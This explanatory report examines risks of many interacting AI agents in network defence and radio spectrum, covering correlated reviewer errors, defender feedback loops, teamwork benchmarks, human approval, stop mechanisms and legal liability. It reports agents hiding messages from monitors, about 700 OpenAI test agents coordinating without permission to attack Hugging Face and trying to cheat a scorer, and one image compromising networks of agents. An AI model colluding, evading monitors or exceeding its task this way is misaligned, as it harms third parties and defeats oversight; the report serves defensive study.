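A supervisor who reads the agents' messages may not notice an arrangement like this. In experiments that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Hammond and colleagues expect better AI to reduce miscoordination but warn that it could worsen conflict and collusion.

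### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Suppose three agents review every generated patch, and each misses 10% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad patches (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. But if all three miss the same patches, 10% get through, as many as with a single reviewer.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a share $c$ of bad patches fools all three, and each reviewer misses enough of the others, independently, to bring its own total to 10%. The share that all three miss is then

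$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^3$$

| Bad patches that fool every reviewer | Each reviewer's miss rate | All three miss | Missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 11 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 50 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 100 |

A blind spot that covers one bad patch in a hundred raises the group's miss rate tenfold, and adding reviewers with the same blind spot can't bring that rate below 1%. Testing the reviewers separately would not reveal this, because each one misses 10% in every row. A tester has to give all three the same bad patches and count those that nobody catches. This test needs a large sample, because even if the three together catch all 300 bad patches in a set, the true rate of joint misses could still be about 1%.

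Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only rich organisations can afford to build the best ones. They recommend using a variety of models, although models from different companies may still share weaknesses because their training data overlap. Systems with different designs can also fail in the same way. In the AI Cyber Challenge, all seven systems failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, and both laboratory agents failed to patch them too.

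Attackers can also exploit weaknesses that agents share. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which one manipulated image compromised a network of up to a million agents as they passed it on. If every compromised agent compromises one more in each round, the number doubles each round and passes a million after 20 rounds.

### How defenders could spread an outage

Agents that respond to each other can also form a feedback loop, in which an action causes events that provoke more of the same action. In an invented example, three defenders, A, B and C, guard different zones of a company's network.

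1. A receives a false alarm about a login server and isolates it.
2. Programs in B's zone can no longer log in, so they keep trying. B interprets the burst of failed logins as password guessing and isolates the servers that sent them.
3. Those servers supplied data to C's zone, where several services now stop at once. C interprets this as a destructive attack and isolates more machines.
4. A sees failures across the network, takes them as confirmation of the original alarm, and keeps the login server isolated.

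No intruder was ever present, and each defender applied a rule that might have worked well in training. Suppose attacks cause nine of every ten sudden outages in a simulator with one defender. A defender that treats every outage as an attack is then right 90% of the time. If other defenders' actions add 30 outages for every original ten, attacks cause only nine of every 40, and the same rule is right 22.5% of the time.

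How far the outage spreads depends on how many further isolations each one causes. Suppose every isolation disrupts four other servers. If the defenders mistake 20% of these disruptions for attacks, each isolation leads to 0.8 more on average, and the outage stops after about five servers have been isolated. At 30%, each isolation leads to 1.2 more on average. After ten rounds, the defenders have isolated about 32 servers, and the number is still growing.

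Hammond and colleagues mention a harmless feedback loop from 2011, in which two pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. If, for example, one program always sets its price 1% below its rival's and the other always sets its price 25% above, each round raises both prices by about 24%.

The three defenders could break their loop by announcing each isolation, so that the others expect the failures it causes. But if an intruder can send false announcements, the defenders may ignore a real attack.

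### Measuring language models as teammates

A team can fail because nobody combines what its members know, even without rival goals or a feedback loop. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested this on problems from law, finance, medicine and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that together settle the answer but leave it uncertain if any one is removed. They then compared three conditions across eight language models.

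| Condition | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| One model receives all the facts | Baseline |
| Each team member receives one fact | 22.9 percentage points lower |
| Each member has to find its fact in longer documents or code | A further 19.9 points lower |

The teams therefore lost almost 23 points by having to communicate, although together they had everything they needed. The combined loss of 42.8 points does not measure the effect of using a team instead of one agent, because the comparison did not test a single model searching all the source material.

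The best way to communicate also depended on who knew what. In the legal problems, letting each speaker choose the next scored 3.9 points higher than having everyone speak at once when the whole team knew one of the facts, but 9.8 points lower when the team included an extra member with no relevant fact. A method that works in one team may therefore fail after a small change in membership.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests how individual models handle a difficult teammate. Its 240 tasks come from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases, coding problems and negotiations. Each of 18 models works on every task alone with all the facts, then in a team where nothing goes wrong, then in a team where a scripted teammate causes trouble. That teammate may, for instance, push for an unsafe shortcut or withhold a vital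 fact. The scores count only tasks that the model can solve alone, which largely separates teamwork from skill at the task.

| Model | Tasks solved alone, of 240 | Score in an ordinary team | Score with a difficult teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 231 | 92.3 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 216 | 88.9 | 45.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1 | 59.9 |
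| Claude Fable 5.1 | 186 | 96.7 | 65.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6 | 19.1 |

All 18 models did worse with the difficult teammate, by 20.2 to 46.6 points. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Argon's score to 82.2, the best result in the study, but no model gained more than 5.7 points this way.

Wu and colleagues conclude that general capability does not guarantee good teamwork, since models of nearly equal capability differ by up to 11 points. Still, across all 18 models, the number of tasks a model solved alone correlates strongly (about 0.83) with its score with a difficult teammate. An organisation that knows only a model's solo results can therefore roughly predict how it will rank as a teammate, but the prediction may be well off. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 15 fewer tasks alone than GLM-5.3 but scored 14 points higher in a difficult team.

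Results also varied widely between kinds of teamwork, which the averages don't show. The five strongest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused unsafe shortcuts in 93% to 98% of tests and always reported misconduct. But when a teammate on their own side demanded an unfair split in a negotiation, they reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. When they took over work in which a weaker model had cheated, their pass rate fell from 97% to 81%. For software repair, that drop matters more than the negotiation result, because an agent often has to continue from another agent's patch or report.

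These tests last only three to eight rounds, and the difficult teammate follows fixed lines. They don't show what happens when hundreds of agents work together for days.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days on OpenAI's premises.

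OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, and they reached private data and parts of its internal systems before the company shut them out on 13 July.

OpenAI had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal system, which led to a security investigation. The company paused some tests, fixed a vulnerability and erased the messages that agents had left for each other. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was not aware of the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the outage in the invented example, the one on 4 July pointed to a real security problem, so defenders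 can't simply learn to ignore outages.

In the messages and logs, some agents became coordinators and assigned jobs, and others passed parts of those jobs on. They developed code words for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but they duplicated work and sometimes interfered with each other. Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped. The agents were looking for a general way to cheat the test's automatic scorer, but never found one.

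The reasons for their behaviour are less certain. METR concludes from the agents' written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help and had "a general inclination to help their 'peers'". However, written reasoning may not show every cause of an action. The agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this explains what happened.

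The agents also shared the false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They spent days looking for ways around this check, which OpenAI had never switched on. Adding more agents did not correct the mistake, and the agents repeated it to newcomers in messages on the board.

METR's analysis may contain shared errors too. The records were so long that its researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that its analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and in one case failed to spell out that an agent's action was malicious. It could not rule out that they were deliberately deceptive. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions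 is missing, except where noted in its report.

The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the conditions were unusual. Many agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed, and some had enough computing budget to run for days. OpenAI had also switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

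The case also does not show that agents built for defence would behave this way. OpenAI had told these agents to break into software. The learned defenders in CAGE 4 choose from a fixed list of commands and exchange eight bits at a time, which leaves them little room to organise anything else. Language-model agents that patch software are a closer comparison, because they write and run code and may share tools and storage. Testers have to run many such agents at once to check whether they are isolated, because a lone agent has no other agent to contact.

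In short tests by Wu and colleagues, the strongest models nearly always resisted a single teammate that pushed for something unsafe. The benchmark's teams have at most five members, so these high refusal rates don't show how agents would respond to a much larger group. At Hugging Face, more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the message board at the time joined in. The models were different, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the agents at Hugging Face were also responding to hundreds of others that had already joined.

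## Limits, human approval and legal responsibility

People can restrict an agent before it acts, block or stop it while it acts, and trace and repair the results afterwards. All three get harder when several agents share a band or a network, because actions that are harmless on their own can do damage together.

### Before an action: certification, permissions and tests

In the United States, manufacturers must obtain certification for most radio transmitters before selling them. For software-defined radios, the FCC's rules also require manufacturers to ensure that a radio loads only approved software, and that this software can't make the radio exceed its approved frequencies and power. This makes it harder for an owner to install a program that takes more of the shared spectrum. But certification mostly concerns frequency and power, so a learning radio that takes every free time slot could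 still pass.

Certification lasts for years, while the frequencies that are safe to use may change within minutes. Machine-readable transmission rules cover the shorter term. Under one such rule, a radio might transmit only while all of these conditions hold:

- Its frequency is between 3600 and 3620 MHz.
- It radiates no more than 1 watt.
- It is at least 5 km from a certain satellite dish.
- It has renewed its permission within the past hour.

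The rule must also specify what happens when a fact is missing. A radio that has lost satellite positioning can't check its distance from the dish, so the safe choice is to treat the condition as failed and not transmit. The software also needs an order of priority for cases where one authority permits a transmission and another forbids it. If prohibitions take priority, an authority can add one without checking every existing permission.

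Software agents need narrow permissions too. A defender that restores machines doesn't need to read patient files or create administrator accounts. The designer also has to assess the combined permissions of all agents that could communicate, not just each agent's own. Suppose agent A can read a company's passwords but can't reach the internet, and agent B can reach the internet but can't read the passwords. If they can exchange messages, together they can leak every password. The assessment has to include communication routes that nobody intended, like those OpenAI's agents used.

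Tests should include unfamiliar partners, but the number of possible teams grows quickly with the number of designs. Five radio designs allow 126 teams of five, including teams with several copies of one design, and ten designs allow 2,002. A regulator could test a random sample, plus the teams that seem most likely to clash. For autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023, Directive 3000.09) requires realistic tests against adversaries that adapt. Many of these weapons also need fresh approval from senior officials if developers substantially change the algorithms, intended environment or expected countermeasures. CAGE 4 would not meet a similar testing requirement for network defenders, because its standard attacker never adapts.

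### During an action: a separate checker

An agent can propose an action and leave a separate program, the checker, to decide whether it goes ahead.

1. The agent sends the proposed action to the checker.
2. The checker compares it with the agent's permissions and the current state of the network.
3. It carries out the action, blocks it, replaces it with a safer one or refers it to a person.
4. It informs the agent of the result and records it.

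The last step prevents the confusion that arose in CAGE 4, where the simulator silently discarded orders. The checker should also be simple and run where the agent can't alter it. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the agent also takes over the checker.

The best measurements of such checks come from simulations and small test networks. When Wadud and colleagues simulated power conflicts, vetting the requests helped a lot, but more than half the decisions still left at least one phone with too weak a signal. Alimohammadi and colleagues' security checks were too slow for the fastest control programs to wait for them every time.

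Checkers can fail together in the same way agents can. Suppose a company has two login servers and a rule that one must always stay up. At the same moment, two defenders each propose to isolate a different server. Each defender's checker confirms that the other server is still running and approves the proposal, so both servers are isolated and nobody can log in. To prevent this, the checkers need a shared record in which each reserves its change before making it, so that the later proposal fails.

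Rate limits have to be shared for the same reason. If each of five defenders may isolate three servers in ten minutes, the team can isolate 15. A limit of three for the whole team would stop a spreading outage much sooner, but an intruder could provoke three false alarms and then attack while the defenders can't isolate any more servers. Once the team reaches its limit, the checker should therefore refer further requests to a person instead of refusing them.

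### A stop command that needs no radio link

A radio that has lost contact with its operator can't receive an order to stop. The usual solution is to let the agent act only while it keeps receiving permission. User devices in CBRS work this way. The operator can stop an agent by not renewing its permission, and a broken link has the same effect.

Choosing how long each permission lasts is difficult. Suppose renewals arrive every ten seconds and the link loses 5% of them at random. If the agent stops after one missed renewal, it stops by accident about every 200 seconds. If it stops only after four in a row, it stops by accident about every 20 days, but a deliberate stop takes up to 40 seconds. Losses also aren't always random, since a jammer can silence the whole network by blocking the renewals.

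Going silent is usually safe for a radio that shares a band with a radar, but much less safe for a cyber defender, because an intruder could cut its link and then proceed undisturbed. A defender that loses contact should fall back to a short list of cautious actions, such as blocking new connections. Halting in the middle of a Restore could leave a machine half rebuilt, so the defender should finish or undo the action in progress and start nothing new.

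Someone also needs the power to stop the agents. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders US national security agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that US forces depend on. A supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in its own agents would therefore have to persuade the agency to stop them. Official guidance for civilian infrastructure also favours letting the operator control when AI features are on or off.

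### What a human supervisor can add

Approving every action would overwhelm most supervisors. In CAGE 4, a person who had to approve each of KEEP's Restores would receive about 78 requests per episode. At most a third of KEEP's Removes and Restores together hit compromised machines. If the same is true of Restores alone, the supervisor should reject at least 52 of those requests. H-MARL Expert would send about 37 requests, about nine of them wrong, but when three in four are right, a tired supervisor may start to approve them all.

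The scripted supervisor that Rice and colleagues tested helped far more against the harsher attacker than against the standard one. Supervision therefore seems to help mainly when an agent faces conditions unlike those in its training. But a real supervisor also knows least about what is happening in those conditions, whereas the script always had information on which machines were compromised.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns of two further risks. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped write the guidance. False alarms distract operators and lead them to make errors. Operators who rely on AI may also miss problems it fails to detect, and lose the skill to run the equipment by hand, which a stop command depends on.

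### When waiting for approval is worth it

Let $w$ be the chance that a proposed action does harm, $H$ the size of that harm, and $d$ the share of harmful actions that an approver would catch. Let $r$ be the chance that the action helps, $L$ the loss for each unit of time that a helpful action is late, and $t$ the time that approval takes. Asking first is worthwhile if

$$w\,d\,H > r\,L\,t$$

The left side is the harm that approval prevents, and the right side is the harm that waiting causes. The comparison leaves out the approver's wages and any good actions refused by mistake. In a memorandum of September 2026 on defences against drones, the Pentagon told commanders to make a similar comparison, weighing the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memorandum also requires a signed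 explanation for any refusal.

The costs in the next three cases are invented, but the comparisons show which facts matter.

**Changing channel within a permitted band.** When interference fills a radio's channel, no data gets through until the radio moves to another. Suppose one move in ten is to a channel that turns out to be busy, and the radio and a neighbour each lose one second of service before the radio moves again. A perfect approver would save an average of $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ seconds of service per move. If approval takes 30 seconds, waiting loses an average of $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ seconds, because nine moves in ten would have restored service immediately, so the radio should choose its channel without approval.

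A move onto a radar's channel could do far more harm, but a 30-second human review is the wrong protection there too. The radio's permission should exclude that channel in advance, so that the checker can refuse the move at once. The engineer or database that sets the permitted band gives the approval that matters.

Suppose a defender sees signs of an intruder on a hospital server that holds patient records, and estimates a 30% chance that the attack is real. If the alarm is false, isolating the server makes 200 staff lose two hours each, or 400 staff-hours. Reaching an on-call engineer for approval takes ten minutes, during which a real intruder has a 20% chance of spreading through the hospital. If that happened, 1,000 staff would lose five eight-hour days each, or 40,000 staff-hours. Waiting for approval therefore adds an average loss of $0.3 \times 0.2 \times 40{,}000 = 2{,}400$ staff-hours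 from real attacks, but avoids only $0.7 \times 400 = 280$ from false alarms. The defender should isolate the server at once, as it should whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 5%.

Now suppose the server controls the pumps that deliver medicines, and the hospital considers losing it without warning as bad as losing the whole network. Approval then prevents $0.7 \times 40{,}000 = 28{,}000$ staff-hours of harm, and the defender should ask for approval first unless it estimates a probability above 83% that the attack is real. Even a real attack may not justify disconnecting the pumps before nurses have taken over by hand, and a security engineer cannot judge that alone.

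A narrower action may avoid the dilemma. Suppose the defender blocks the server's connections to other servers but leaves the wards connected, at a cost of 20 staff-hours if the alarm is false, and that this cuts the intruder's chance of spreading from 20% to 2%. Blocking these connections and then asking about the rest costs

$$0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 0.02 \times 40{,}000 = 254$$

staff-hours on average. This is slightly better than immediate isolation for the records server and far better than either alternative for the pumps.

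**Releasing a patch.** Suppose an agent has written a patch for a program with 100,000 installations, and the patch passes every test. At the rates Team Atlanta found in 2026, about one such patch in five is wrong even with the best combination of agent and model, and perhaps 8% would break something. Suppose also that a patch that breaks something breaks 10,000 installations, and that ten broken installations are as harmful as one taken over by an attacker. If a reviewer catches half of the patches that would break something, review prevents on average $0.08 \times 0.5 \times 1{,}000 = 40$ units of harm per patch reviewed, where one unit is the harm of one installation being taken over.

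If attackers take over 20 installations a day, each day of delay adds $0.8 \times 20 = 16$ units of loss, since only four patches in five fix the flaw. Review is then worthwhile if it takes less than two and a half days. If attackers take over 200 a day, the limit is six hours. A maintainer can gain time with a temporary measure, such as a firewall rule that drops messages longer than 64 bytes. Releasing the patch to 1% of users first also limits the damage, but only from faults that those users notice, so a patch that opens a new security hole could pass this stage too.

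The maintainer is the natural approver, because maintainers know what the program is supposed to withstand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September, the US military has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions in its software. Developers remain fully accountable for the code.

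Somebody also has to decide beforehand what happens if the approver doesn't answer.

| Decision | Approval in advance | Approval at the time | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change channel in a permitted band | Regulator or database sets the band | None | The radio carries on within its permission |
| Isolate the records server | Security and clinical managers set the conditions | None, but a person checks soon afterwards | The server stays isolated |
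| Isolate the pump server | The same managers allow the narrow block only | Security engineer and senior clinician together | The narrow block stays, and the agent calls the next person on the list |
| Release a patch | Maintainers set the tests and the stages of release | A maintainer | The patch waits, and the temporary measure stays |

### After an action: logs, rollback and reports

A useful log records what an agent observed, what it did, when, and under whose permission. CISA recommends giving AI systems their own identity in logs, distinct from those of users and ordinary machines. With several agents, the log also has to show the order of events. If one program cuts a base station's power and another tilts its antenna 50 milliseconds later, clocks that differ by 100 milliseconds can reverse the apparent cause and effect. Agents should not be able to change the log, or an intruder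 could use them to rewrite it. The Pentagon's software rules add a record of which models and versions helped write or test the code, so that the department can trace other code from the same model if it proves faulty.

Rollback means returning to an earlier state. CISA advises operators to define a known good state, so that they know when to restore a system from a backup. Rollback may be simple with one agent, but with several, undoing one change can make matters worse. Suppose an energy-saving program lowers a cell's power, and the neighbouring cell raises its power to cover the gap. If an engineer reverses only the first change, both cells transmit at high power and interfere with each other. The engineer has to reverse the later change too, which requires a log that links the two changes. Rolling back a patch also restores the original flaw, which attackers may have learned about from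 the patch.

Organisations don't always plan for this stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey that GAO published in October 2026 of ten officials, each responsible for one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six had identified risks in using it. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that manages education on the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

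### Duties for radios and for software makers

US law forbids anyone to interfere wilfully or maliciously with licensed or authorised radio communications. Unlicensed devices must accept the interference they receive, and their operators must switch them off if the FCC finds that they cause harmful interference. These rules apply whether a person or a program chose the frequency. Network defence can also break them. In 2014, the hotel company Marriott paid $600,000 to settle an FCC investigation after its staff used a Wi-Fi security system to disconnect guests' personal hotspots. An automatic defender that treats unknown networks as hostile could easily do the same.

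In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026. For example, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using the overflow in its message handler must report it by the deadlines on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday, it must send an early warning.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it must send a full notification.
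- Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it must send a final report.

Severe security incidents have the same early deadlines, and the final report is due within a month. The manufacturer reports once, through a shared platform, to the incident response team of the country where it has its main establishment. That team normally passes the report to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this in exceptional cases.

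The reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. An agent's proof of vulnerability doesn't trigger it, so most of the flaws that AI systems find aren't covered. The Commission places the duty on manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) refers to "all entities". The duty also applies to products already on the market, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) points out, while most of the Act's other obligations start on 11 December 2027. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, but they don't have to search their old products for flaws.

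The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, and a customer's complaint or a news report is enough to make it aware. It is less clear when the period starts if the company's own monitoring agent records an attack on Friday night and nobody reads the alert until Monday. A cautious manufacturer should have the agent alert someone immediately, even at night.

### Duties for operators of critical infrastructure

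The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, keep automatic logs and design for human oversight. Operators must assign trained people to supervise them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety laws.

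These duties may not apply to many agents in this field. The Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the category of safety components, so an agent that only defends networks would probably not count as one. An agent that allocates frequencies for ordinary phone calls may not count either, unless people's safety depends directly on it. The Act also does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

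CISA's guidance has no legal force, but it covers part of this gap. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment without a person in the loop, and to define thresholds at which the system reverts to ordinary automation or manual control. It also favours designs in which the equipment's network sends data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent way in. A defender that isolates machines can't work entirely under that restriction, because it must also send commands.

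The American Hospital Association (2025) recommends the guidance to hospitals for plant systems such as energy, ventilation and life safety. The records server in the earlier example isn't a plant system, but the pumps are closer to the equipment the guidance is meant for. A hospital that applied the same approval rule to both would act too slowly on the server or too hastily on the pumps.

### Why the US weapons directive leaves out cyber operations

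Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A system that can't complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or request further operator input. Many systems need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

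None of this applies to cyber operations, because the 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", as DefenseScoop (2023) noted at the time. The exclusion does not distinguish defence from attack. The 2012 version also exempted cyber weapons, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. CSIS adds that the 2012 version did not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it did.

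The directive does cover non-kinetic force, so an autonomous jammer would fall under it if the department classes the jammer as a weapon system. A jammer that uses only non-lethal force against equipment is exempt from the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a site against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, presumably because they have to respond so fast.

In June 2026, NSPM-11 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the updated directive still excludes cyber operations. Even if it does, military cyber agents are still subject to NSPM-11, which holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use at every level. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is a much looser requirement than approval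 by named officials before development and again before use.

### Who answers for joint harm

An agent has no money or legal standing, so any claim has to be made against a person or an organisation. That is straightforward if all the agents have one owner. For example, when OpenAI's agents organised themselves without permission, controlling them was OpenAI's job alone.

Identifying the cause of harm is harder when several owners are involved. Suppose a satellite dish can tolerate 10 units of interference, and three networks each contribute 4, for a total of 12. The dish would have worked if any one of them had not transmitted, so each network is a cause of the harm. If a fourth network also contributes 4, the total is 16, and removing any one network still leaves 12. Each owner can then truthfully argue that not transmitting would not have prevented the harm. A court that asks only whether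 the harm would have happened without this defendant would find nobody responsible, so courts often use other tests when there are several sufficient causes.

Fault should depend on who broke a rule or had the best chance to prevent the harm.

| What happened | Who should normally answer |
|---|---|
| One network exceeded its permission | Its operator, or the manufacturer if the radio ignored a correct limit |
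| Every network kept to its permission, but the total was too high | The database company that calculated the permissions |
| A network's false report misled the others | The owner of that network |
| Programs from different suppliers clashed in one phone network | The phone company, which chose the combination and may have contractual claims against the suppliers |
| Independent owners' agents clashed, and nobody coordinated them | The owners together, in shares that reflect their contributions and precautions |

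The last case is the least settled. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, deals with part of it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide it among themselves. But the directive protects only individuals, against harm such as injury and damaged property or data. A phone company that loses revenue because of a rival's radios would have to rely on other law or on a contract.

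Contracts are probably the most practical tool, because they let owners agree before anything goes wrong which logs to keep, who may read them and how to split losses. CISA likewise advises operators to define everyone's role in advance to avoid disputes over liability. A contract could also make an owner who refuses to share logs bear more of the losses, which would remove the advantage of hiding evidence.

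### Central and distributed control

A central controller can add up interference from all the agents, stop two defenders from isolating the last two login servers, and keep a single ordered log. It also gives injured parties an obvious organisation to hold responsible. But if every agent needs its permission to act, a controller that is unreachable 0.1% of the time would silence the whole network for almost nine hours a year. An attacker who takes over the controller controls every agent, and rival companies have to trust it with their plans.

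Agents that decide locally respond faster and can continue working when links fail. Ullah and colleagues found that poor communication hurt a team under one commander more than a team that divided its tasks by auction. A local agent's mistake may also stay local. However, no agent can check a total that depends on agents it can't detect, and after an accident the evidence is scattered among several owners.

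If the central controller sets limits and the agents choose within them, there is much less need to choose between central control and agent autonomy. Suppose twelve radios share an interference limit of 12 units. The controller could give each radio a fixed allowance of 1 unit, which would keep the total within the limit without any messages. But if only four radios were transmitting, two-thirds of the limit would go unused. With a working link, the controller could temporarily raise the allowance of those four radios to 3 units each. A radio that lost contact would return to 1 unit.

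Even in this design, a silent radio that loses contact must not use its fixed allowance until the controller has detected the lost contact and the temporary allowances have run out. If it started at once, while the other four radios still had 3 units each, the total would rise to 13.
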